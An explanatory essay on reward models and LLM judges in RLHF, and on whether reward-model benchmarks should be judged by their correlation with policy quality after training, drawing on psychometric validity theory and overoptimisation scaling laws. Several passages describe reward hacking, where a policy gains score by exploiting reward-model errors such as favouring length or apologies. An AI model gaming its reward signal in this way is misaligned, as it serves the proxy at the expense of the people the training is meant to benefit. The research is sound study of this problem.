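# Testing reward-model and judge benchmarks by their correlation with results after training

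## Reward models, judges and how their benchmarks are checked

A large language model first learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text. After this stage it will continue a question as readily as answer it, so developers train it further. Much of this further training requires a way to grade answers. A program can check some answers, such as the result of a sum. People could grade the rest, but they are slow and expensive, so other models do most of the grading. A reward model is a language model adapted to take in a prompt and an answer and return a single number, where a higher number should mean a better answer. A judge is a general language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers in words.

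The language model whose answers are graded is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When the grades derive from human comparisons between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions; collect preference data and fit a reward model to them; then sample answers from the language model and optimise it against the reward model's ratings.

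A developer training a policy can choose from well over a hundred reward models, and reward-model benchmarks are meant to help with that choice. Each benchmark can score any reward model or judge on a fixed set of answers, with known better and worse ones. But the developer cares about downstream performance, which is the measured quality of the policy after training with the reward model. The usual evidence that a benchmark predicts downstream performance is a correlation between benchmark scores and downstream performance.

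### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The standard way to build a reward model, which Lambert gives in code, starts from an existing language model. That model produces a list of numbers at each word or word-piece of the prompt and answer, and a small added layer converts the list at the end of the answer into the score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A language model can also label the pairs. One of the two data sets that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used to train reward models in *RewardBench 2* consists of about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled.

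A label gives only an order, and the reward model has to produce numbers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry supplied the bridge in 1952, in a paper on ranking by paired comparison. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice, and training lowers the average penalty. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores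 the labeller's choice two points above the other response, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. This is why Liu and colleagues say that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A 7 from one reward model therefore doesn't indicate a better answer than a 5 from another, and Malik and colleagues convert scores to ranks before comparing across reward models. The data also don't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another, since both answers in a pair always share a prompt. The formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale of quality. Labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the fitted rewards.

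Lambert lists some related models with similar names. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and learns from individual answers marked right or wrong rather than from pairs. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Both appear mainly in work on mathematics and code. Below, "reward model" means the kind that gives a whole answer one score, unless otherwise noted.

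### Judges

A single number comes with no reasons attached. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, count this lack of interpretability among the main limits of the standard reward model, along with poor use of what the underlying language model can do. A judge writes out a critique before its verdict, and it can reason at length or vote over several attempts. It also brings biases of its own, such as a preference for answers in a certain position or for text the same model wrote. (The border between the two is blurred. Some systems ask a language model whether an answer is correct and take the probability of the word "yes" as the score.)

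Malik and colleagues tried two common ways of getting a verdict from a judge. They showed it all the candidate answers at once and asked for the best, or showed it one answer at a time and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. The judge often gave several candidates the same rating. A rating can be used directly as a reward, and a choice between answers can be used to label training pairs.

A judge is a model plus a prompt, and the prompt matters considerably for its accuracy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had judges pick the correct answer from pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% over five subject areas with one widely used judging prompt and 59% with another.

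### What the scores are used for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) does change the weights. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. A second model, the value function, estimates what score to expect, which makes the updates less noisy. The quantity to maximise is the average score minus a penalty,

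$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and the second term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may gain score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

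GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, usually then dividing by the spread of scores in the group. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, and these are all the Bradley-Terry fit can determine.

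DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on a fixed set of ranked pairs, without scoring new answers during training. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write an answer. Here $\beta$ plays the role of $\tau$ above. Humans alone can rank the pairs, or a reward model can pick the better answer in each pair before training.

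### What a benchmark score is

Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model or judge puts the better answer first. Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. One item gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct answer works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The three wrong answers all conclude that it is obtuse, two of them after asserting that 80° is more than 90°. The reward model scores each of the four answers separately and gets the point only if the correct one scores highest, so guessing earns 25%, compared with 50% on a benchmark of pairs. A judge that gives the correct answer the top rating but ties it with others gets half a point for a two-way tie and a quarter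 for a four-way tie.

The benchmark covers six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers), and the overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. In the first five domains, a win counts the same whatever its margin. The last domain has a separate scoring rule that also takes into account the gaps between scores.

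Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, defines the better answer in two ways. In one part, which has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, the better answer is the correct one, as checked by a program. The other part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. In those pairs the better answer is the one that got the vote, and ties do not count.

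### The checking procedure

Checking a benchmark requires training and evaluating policies, which is the work the benchmark is meant to save. The experiment by Frick and colleagues is a convenient example because they ran every step, including collecting human votes on the trained policies.

1. Choose several reward models. Frick and colleagues took nine, all general-purpose and all strong on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. They expected strong ones to be the hardest to tell apart.
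2. Score each reward model on the benchmark. This gives the first column of numbers.
3. Use each reward model on the same policy, with everything else held fixed. The policy here was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Every reward model scored the same 128,000 answers. Its favourite for each prompt became the "chosen" answer, and one drawn from a random place in its ranking became the "rejected" one. DPO on the nine resulting data sets produced nine policies.
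4. Measure each policy. Frick and colleagues put theirs on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with a few unmodified models. They collected 12,190 votes and turned them into one rating per model, with the Bradley-Terry formula again. The ratings are the second column.
5. Correlate the two columns.

In step 3, the starting policy, the prompts and the training recipe are all the same, so any difference between the final policies that is not noise must come from the reward model.

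Other teams use the same general method but change details such as the type of scorer or the outcome measured. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N with one group of reward models and PPO with another, and used the policies' average score on standard tests as the outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for matching individual users' tastes, is also checked against results from both best-of-N and PPO. *R-Align* (2026) uses judges as the scorers and measures the performance of policies trained on their verdicts. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling dialogues, measures how closely the selected replies resemble a reference counsellor's.

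### Three correlation coefficients

Studies report step 5 with different statistics, and the choice of statistic can make the same data look stronger or weaker. Suppose five reward models have the following results, with rank 1 as the lowest.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Policy's outcome | Benchmark rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 65 | 52 | 2 | 3 |
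| C | 70 | 51 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 75 | 55 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 80 | 54 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Take each number's distance from its column's average (70 and 52.4 here), multiply the two distances for each reward model, add up the products, and divide by a term that brings the result between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{55}{\sqrt{250 \times 17.2}} \approx 0.84$$

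Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, is Pearson's applied to the ranks, so it measures whether the two orders agree and ignores the size of the gaps. Without ties there is a shortcut that uses the difference $d$ between each reward model's two ranks. In the table those differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, ignoring signs, and their squares add up to 4:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.80$$

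Kendall's correlation, $\tau$ (unrelated to the penalty constant above), compares reward models in pairs. Five reward models make ten pairs. In eight of them, the reward model with the higher benchmark score also has the better policy, and in the other two, B with C and D with E, it has the worse one. The coefficient is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, $(8-2)/10 = 0.60$. It is the most direct of the three correlations to interpret, because a value of 0.60 means that the benchmark ranks a random pair of these reward models correctly 80% of the time.

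The values 0.84, 0.80 and 0.60 all describe the same table, so a Kendall coefficient of 0.60 in one study does not indicate a worse benchmark than a Pearson coefficient of 0.80 in another. The coefficients also react differently to an outlier. If D's policy had scored 65 instead of 55, the ranks would be the same and so would Spearman's and Kendall's values, but Pearson's would fall to 0.54.

Malik and colleagues' study and *R-Align* use Pearson's coefficient, while *PRMB* uses Spearman's. Frick and colleagues also say they use Pearson's, though one of their captions describes it as a correlation between rankings, which taken literally would make it Spearman's. Their benchmark also uses Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients to score each reward model, by comparing its ranking of 20 language models with the ranking from human votes. Those coefficients are benchmark scores and are separate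 from the correlation between benchmark scores and results after training.

### One reward model, one data point

When a benchmark is tested by its correlation with results after training, each reward model supplies one data point, however many prompts the benchmark contains. Preference Proxy Evaluations has 18,593 prompts, but its correlation with human votes on the trained policies is based on only nine reward models. More prompts would make the benchmark scores more precise, and collecting more than the existing 12,190 votes would do the same for the human ratings, but neither would add data points. *PRMB* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with a p-value of about 0.036, which would be consistent with a test that also used nine reward models.

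Cost limits how many reward models these checks include. Frick and colleagues say they stopped at nine because training and human evaluation were so expensive. Best-of-N takes far less compute, since the policy writes its answers once and each additional reward model only has to score them. Malik and colleagues could therefore include 113 reward models in their best-of-N check, compared with 17 in their PPO check, where each reward model needs its own training runs.

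With so few data points, small changes in the outcomes can noticeably change the coefficient. Swapping the outcomes of D and E in the table, which are one point apart, raises Kendall's coefficient from 0.60 to 0.80 and Pearson's from 0.84 to 0.91. Policies trained with near-identical reward models can differ by about one point. Two of the 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment had the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3.

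## The argument that only results after training count

Frick and colleagues begin their paper with what they call the "ultimate test" of a reward model, which is whether it leads to a good policy. A reward model supplies the signal for training, they reason, so in principle "only the downstream LLM performance matters" (LLM is short for large language model). Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

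1. A reward model exists to produce a good policy.
2. A test of a tool is good only so far as it predicts how well the tool does its job.
3. The correlation across reward models between benchmark scores and downstream performance measures how well the benchmark predicts.
4. Therefore a benchmark without this correlation is of no use.

Frick and colleagues never write line 4 in those words, but they compare their benchmark with RewardBench in a table that has a column for verified results after training, where RewardBench gets a "No". Later work uses the same reasoning. *R-Align* defends a new score for judges on the grounds that it correlates better with training results. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces the benchmark MRMBench and calls it a reliable reference because its scores correlate strongly with how well the trained models perform.

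The phrase "without this correlation" can mean that nobody has run the training experiment, or that somebody has run it and found no relation. Only the second is evidence against a benchmark, and the "No" in the table means only that RewardBench was untested. Frick and colleagues' own experiment then gave evidence against RewardBench, at least among strong reward models. The argument also sets no threshold for how strong the correlation must be. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and presents these figures as support for its benchmark because two rival benchmarks do worse.

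The argument is still appealing, because a training experiment can at least prove a benchmark's authors wrong, and the alternative is often no check at all. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half came with neither evidence nor a reasoned case that they measure what they are supposed to.

### The weaker version: accuracy as a prerequisite

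Malik and colleagues agree that a good benchmark should predict downstream performance, but they conclude only that a high accuracy score is necessary for strong RLHF training, not sufficient. Training with some of the top-scoring reward models on their benchmark produced poor policies because those models came from a different family of checkpoints than the policy. They therefore advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and rerunning it in one's own setup, rather than downloading the model.

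The two versions predict different patterns in the data. If accuracy predicts results as the strong version requires, the points should lie near a rising line. If accuracy is only a prerequisite, high scorers can train good or poor policies, but low scorers should train only poor ones. A benchmark can then be useful even with a modest correlation. Suppose ten reward models split evenly into high and low scorers. All five low scorers train poor policies, while two of the high scorers train good policies and three train poor ones. With 1 for "high" and "good" and 0 for "low" and "poor", Pearson's correlation is only 0.5. Yet a developer who discards the low scorers loses no model that trains a good policy, and the chance that a random pick trains one doubles from 20% to 40%.

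High ranking accuracy may not even be a prerequisite for good results after training. Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering of two answers as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, in which some of a reward model's errors are harmless and some even help. A reward model with mediocre accuracy could therefore train a good policy if most of its errors were harmless. The same paper proposes versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much harm each error does. Across three families of language models, these usually correlate better with results after training than standard ranking accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

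So the weaker version is best read as a rule of thumb. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, policies trained with low-scoring reward models tended to be worse, and developers can use that part of the pattern to screen reward models.

### Scorers with other jobs

A reward model needn't be used for training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists five uses: optimising a policy, reranking answers, filtering data, automating evaluation, and controlling a model while it runs. Best-of-N sampling is a form of reranking, and what matters there is the quality of the answers the reward model picks.

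Filtering and labelling data are closer to training, because the scorer decides which examples or preferences go into a data set that another model then learns from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building preference data cheaply, uses a large Qwen 3 model as a judge to annotate answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than this judge on RewardBench 2, where it leads the published table of top models at 84.1, but it was rejected because its annotations made the fine-tuned models significantly worse in early experiments. The paper gives no figures for the drop. The result still supports the argument, because the benchmark ranked the wrong scorer higher and only a training run revealed the mistake.

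Judges can also be used to compare finished models rather than to train new ones. A company that wants to know which of its models people will prefer can have a judge compare their answers and then add up the verdicts. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the blog post that accompanied Frick and colleagues' paper, suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, like training, while Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank models. A reward model can score poorly on one measure and well on the other. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with 56.6% of the human votes on hard prompts, the lowest of the 29 reward models and judges in the table. Yet when its verdicts were used to rank 20 language models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, higher than that of any other reward model. This can happen because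 errors that fall evenly on all 20 models cancel out in the totals.

The policy that Frick and colleagues trained with this reward model got about the same human rating as the unmodified starting model. More generally, they found that a reward model's ability to rank whole models had almost no correlation with how well the policy it trained performed. By line 4, measures of that ability are useless, but they are the natural measures for someone choosing an automatic judge to compare finished models.

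A developer may also want to know what a reward model rewards before using it. MRMBench has six tasks, each for one dimension of preference, meaning one aspect of a good answer such as harmlessness. It uses probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect that aspect from the reward model's internal numbers. *Probing Preference Representations* adds a way to identify which dimensions the reward model draws on when it scores a particular answer. An auditor could use this to find, for example, that harmlessness barely affects a reward model's scores, which would be worth knowing whatever the average quality of the policies.

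Defenders can reply that each of these uses has its own outcome, and that a benchmark should predict whichever outcome the user cares about. This reply works well for reranking, data filtering and model comparison. It also works for auditing, but there one would have to train a policy and check whether it acquired the predicted flaw, since a change in its average score would not be enough to tell. However, accepting the reply means giving up line 4, because a benchmark that fails for training could still pass for another use.

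### Criterion, content and construct validity

Psychologists had much the same dispute in the 1950s about tests of people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished several ways to show that a test is valid.

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with an outcome the tester wants to predict. The investigator gives the test, gets an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes a correlation. The content of the test is irrelevant. For example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. A study that correlates benchmark scores with downstream performance has this design, with reward models in place of people.

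Content validity depends on whether the test items fairly sample the tasks the tester is interested in, not on any later outcome. For a spelling test, the tester defines a range of words and samples from it systematically.

Construct validity is needed when a test is meant to measure a quality, such as anxiety, that no single outcome or set of tasks adequately defines. The investigator asks what accounts for the differences in scores and collects many kinds of evidence, including evidence against rival explanations. Scores on reward-model benchmarks have rival explanations too. The table in LMArena's post includes NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, simply favours longer answers. Its choices matched 59.8% of human votes on hard prompts, ahead of five actual reward models. It picked a correct answer over an incorrect one only 46% of the time, worse than guessing. A reward model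 could therefore get a respectable score on human votes without much ability to recognise a good answer.

The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, defended the claim that a test is only as good as its predictions. She held that only a specifically defined criterion can validate a test objectively, and that to claim anything beyond the criterion is "pure speculation". Cronbach and Meehl disagreed, partly because the criterion may be no better than the test. For example, someone might propose that counting the dots in a drawing is a sign of compulsive rigidity, and check this against psychiatrists' ratings. A psychiatrist might then explain that he rated one patient as rigid because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. Anyone who doubts the criterion can look for a better one to check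 it against, and then a better one still, which leads to what Cronbach and Meehl, borrowing a phrase, call "infinite frustration".

The votes that Frick and colleagues used as their outcome have the same weakness, because visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for an answer because they like its style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' ratings for style, the correlations with the human-vote part of their benchmark fell slightly, while those with the correctness part did not change. The human-vote part and the outcome both came from Chatbot Arena. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement supports validity only alongside an explanation of why they measure the intended property. The drop here was small, so shared taste in style probably explains only a little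 of the correlation.

Defenders have a good reply in Cronbach and Meehl's own account of intelligence testing. Psychologists first accepted Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and they would have discarded it otherwise. They came to trust the test over a teacher who disagreed with it only much later. Reward-model benchmarks are new, and most have a much weaker record than intelligence tests had by 1955, so there is little reason to trust a new one whose scores don't agree with any outcome.

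### Tests of factual and safety judgement

Some benchmark scores seem informative without any correlation with results after training. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts. Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers to them, as well as answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models independently judged the accuracy of each answer, and an answer received a label only if they agreed. The safety part has 450 prompts and tests whether a reward model prefers the right response, which may be to comply or to refuse. Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand. A developer whose reward model does no better than guessing on either part has learned something about the model and doesn't need a training run to confirm it.

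A downstream correlation can be the wrong evidence to ask for. The best-of-N check on RewardBench 2 used seven downstream tests covering mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction following, factual questions and general chat, but none covering safety. A low correlation between the benchmark's safety scores and those results would not show that the safety items were bad, and a high one would mostly show that reward models good at one thing tend to be good at others.

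Malik and colleagues use this kind of reasoning themselves. Two parts of their benchmark, staying on topic and handling questions with several right answers, had lower correlations with the best-of-N results. They answer that the downstream tests don't directly cover these skills, which may still be valuable. That is reasonable, but anyone whose benchmark had a disappointing correlation could say the same. Testing the explanation would require adding a downstream test that does cover the skill and seeing whether the correlation appears.

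The defenders' best reply is that content validity is hard to achieve, though easy to claim. A reward model might learn to spot the errors that a language model makes when told to and still miss the ones it makes by accident. Frick and colleagues object to artificial errors in benchmarks because answers with such errors are unlike those that a reward model sees during training. But their solution was to collect natural answers and check them by program, and one can see without training a policy that this improves the content. So the reply is more a reason to distrust carelessly built items than to demand a correlation from every benchmark. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) takes a similar view in medicine, where the outcome might be how patients fare. It argues that criterion validity matters but may not be enough on its own to establish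 that a test is valid.

### One outcome, many causes

The quality of a trained policy also depends on the starting model, the prompts, the training method and its settings, and the way somebody measures the result. A simple model separates these influences. If $y_{ij}$ is the quality of the policy that reward model $i$ produces in pipeline $j$, then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

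where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is what the reward model contributes in any pipeline, $b_j$ is what the pipeline contributes with any reward model, and $c_{ij}$ is specific to the combination.

Frick and colleagues varied only the reward model, which answers the worry about pipelines. In the formula, $b_j$ is the same for all their policies, so it drops out of the correlation. But an experiment in one pipeline can't separate $a_i$ from $c_{ij}$. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

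| Reward model | Policy's quality in pipeline 1 | Policy's quality in pipeline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 |
| B | 57 | 58 |

A perfectly controlled experiment in pipeline 1 would show that A is three points better than B. A developer who therefore chose A for pipeline 2 would get a result six points worse than with B. A benchmark that ranked A above B would match the results in pipeline 1 but not in pipeline 2, even though the benchmark and the reward models were the same.

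Results carry over from one pipeline to the next if $c_{ij}$ is small, as the defender can hope, but Malik and colleagues' finding about families of checkpoints is evidence that it can be large. Frick and colleagues also caution that methods such as PPO may need different things from a reward model than DPO does.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. They say that this coefficient, together with the experimental and sampling conditions, completely describes the test's predictive validity, and that nothing follows about other situations. They add that practical users of tests, such as counsellors, usually have to make forecasts about situations for which nobody has measured the correlation, so they must rely on a general understanding of what the test measures. A developer with a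 new policy and a new training recipe is in the same position, and knowing that a reward model is weak at mathematics may be a better guide than a correlation from somebody else's pipeline.

### The argument restated

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies the theory of psychological testing to automatic measures of text quality, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that one validates the inferences drawn from a score and not the test itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks benchmark authors to state the intended interpretation, the population, the testing procedure and the decision that the score is meant to inform. With those details filled in, the argument becomes:

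1. A developer plans to use a reward model or judge in one particular way, in one particular pipeline, and cares about one particular outcome.
2. For that decision, a benchmark is useful so far as it helps to predict the outcome.
3. A correlation across comparable reward models, measured in the same pipeline or a similar one, is evidence that it does.
4. Without such evidence, the developer has no demonstrated reason to treat a higher overall score as a forecast of that outcome.

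Line 4 now concerns only a missing forecast, so the developer can still use the benchmark to rule out a reward model that prefers false answers, or to choose a judge for comparing models. The evidence a benchmark needs depends on what it is recommended for. A test of factual judgement needs evidence that its labels are right and that its errors resemble real ones, while a benchmark for choosing a reward model for PPO needs PPO results. The MRMBench paper recommends its benchmark both for finding out what a reward model has learned and as a guide for developing better ones, so the paper needs both kinds of evidence.

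## Why downstream performance is not one quantity

Under the restated argument, a developer has to say which outcome the benchmark should predict. "Downstream performance" is not specific enough, because it is defined only for a given optimisation method, amount of optimisation, starting policy and measure of the result. The amount of optimisation is easy to overlook, but changing it alone can reverse the ranking of two reward models.

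### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Optimisation increases with a larger N in best-of-N sampling, and with more updates or a weaker penalty in PPO. The usual common scale is the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, which is also the quantity in the PPO penalty. Each answer from the optimised policy has a probability ratio, which is how many times more likely that policy is to write it than the starting policy was. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimised policy's answers, and it is zero if the policy has not changed.

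For best-of-N sampling, a short calculation gives the value. Take an answer that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of what the policy writes. Best-of-N picks it only if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and it could be any of the $N$ samples. Best-of-N therefore makes the answer $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

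This is 0.64 for N = 4 and 4.55 for N = 256, so 64 times as many answers raise it only about sevenfold.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance.

### How true reward rises and falls

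Gao and colleagues wanted to measure the true reward at many values of $d$, which would have taken too many human labels. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and defined its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs and optimised a policy against each one while tracking the large model's score.

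One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100 answers it picked one about a tornado. Its own score for the pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, whose true reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Single prompts jump about like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. For best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning with PPO, the curves are

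$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model (unrelated to the $a_i$ and $b_j$ of the pipeline model above). Roughly, $a$ determines how fast true reward rises at first, and $b$ determines how fast the benefit wears off. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, with a gain of $a^2/4b$. The other curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Past the peak, the reward model's score keeps rising while true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

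Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$.

They trace $a$ and $b$ to different kinds of error. If a reward model's score is true reward plus random noise, some answers score highly only because of the noise. As the policy is optimised, true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will push the policy past the length where this holds. The cue can be arbitrary.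 In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose a developer using best-of-N sampling has two reward models, A with $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.30$, and B with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.15$. A gives larger gains at first, but its benefit declines twice as fast. The values of $a$ and $b$ are invented, and the gains are calculated from the best-of-N formula.

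| N | KL divergence | d | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.66 | 1.06 |

A wins at N = 4 and B wins clearly at N = 256. The curves cross where $1.0 - 0.30d = 0.8 - 0.15d$, at $d = 1.33$, or N of about 15. A benchmark gives each reward model one overall score, so it can only place A above B, B above A, or the two tied. None of these is right at both N = 4 and N = 256. As with the two pipelines in the earlier example, a ranking that matches one study's results will contradict the other's.

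It is less clear how often real reward models cross like this. For two to cross, one must do better early and the other must hold up longer, and Gao and colleagues' reward models mostly don't show this trade-off. Their larger models had a smaller $b$, and under PPO the same $a$ fitted every size. With equal $a$, the reward model with the smaller $b$ stays ahead at every $d$ above 1. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons do about equally well at N = 1,000, whatever their mix of size and training data. So one number may be enough for a family of reward models that differ only in size and amount of data.

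Developers usually choose among reward models that different teams built from different data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of varying quality, and that accuracy alone may not capture overoptimisation. Overoptimisation can also start early. When Frick and colleagues had each reward model pick from up to 32 answers to programming problems, many models' picks got worse as the number of answers grew.

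### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later evidence supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit, and used the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well, so these data can't distinguish the two shapes.

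Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data gives higher true reward and less overoptimisation, but no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

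$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

At first the gain grows with $d = \sqrt{K}$, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, the comparisons give no more information about which answers are best, and further optimisation risks fitting the reward model's errors. Doubling the data raises this limit on $K$ by at most about 0.7.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gain for N up to 8,192. The rule explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ did nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They leave tests with human preferences and actual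 policy training to future work.

The right amount of optimisation for a correlation study therefore differs between reward models. A fixed N of 256 may be too much for a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons but well within the usable range for one trained on 500,000. A benchmark that mostly measures how much data a reward model was trained on would then predict results better at N = 256 than at N = 4.

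### The method and the starting policy

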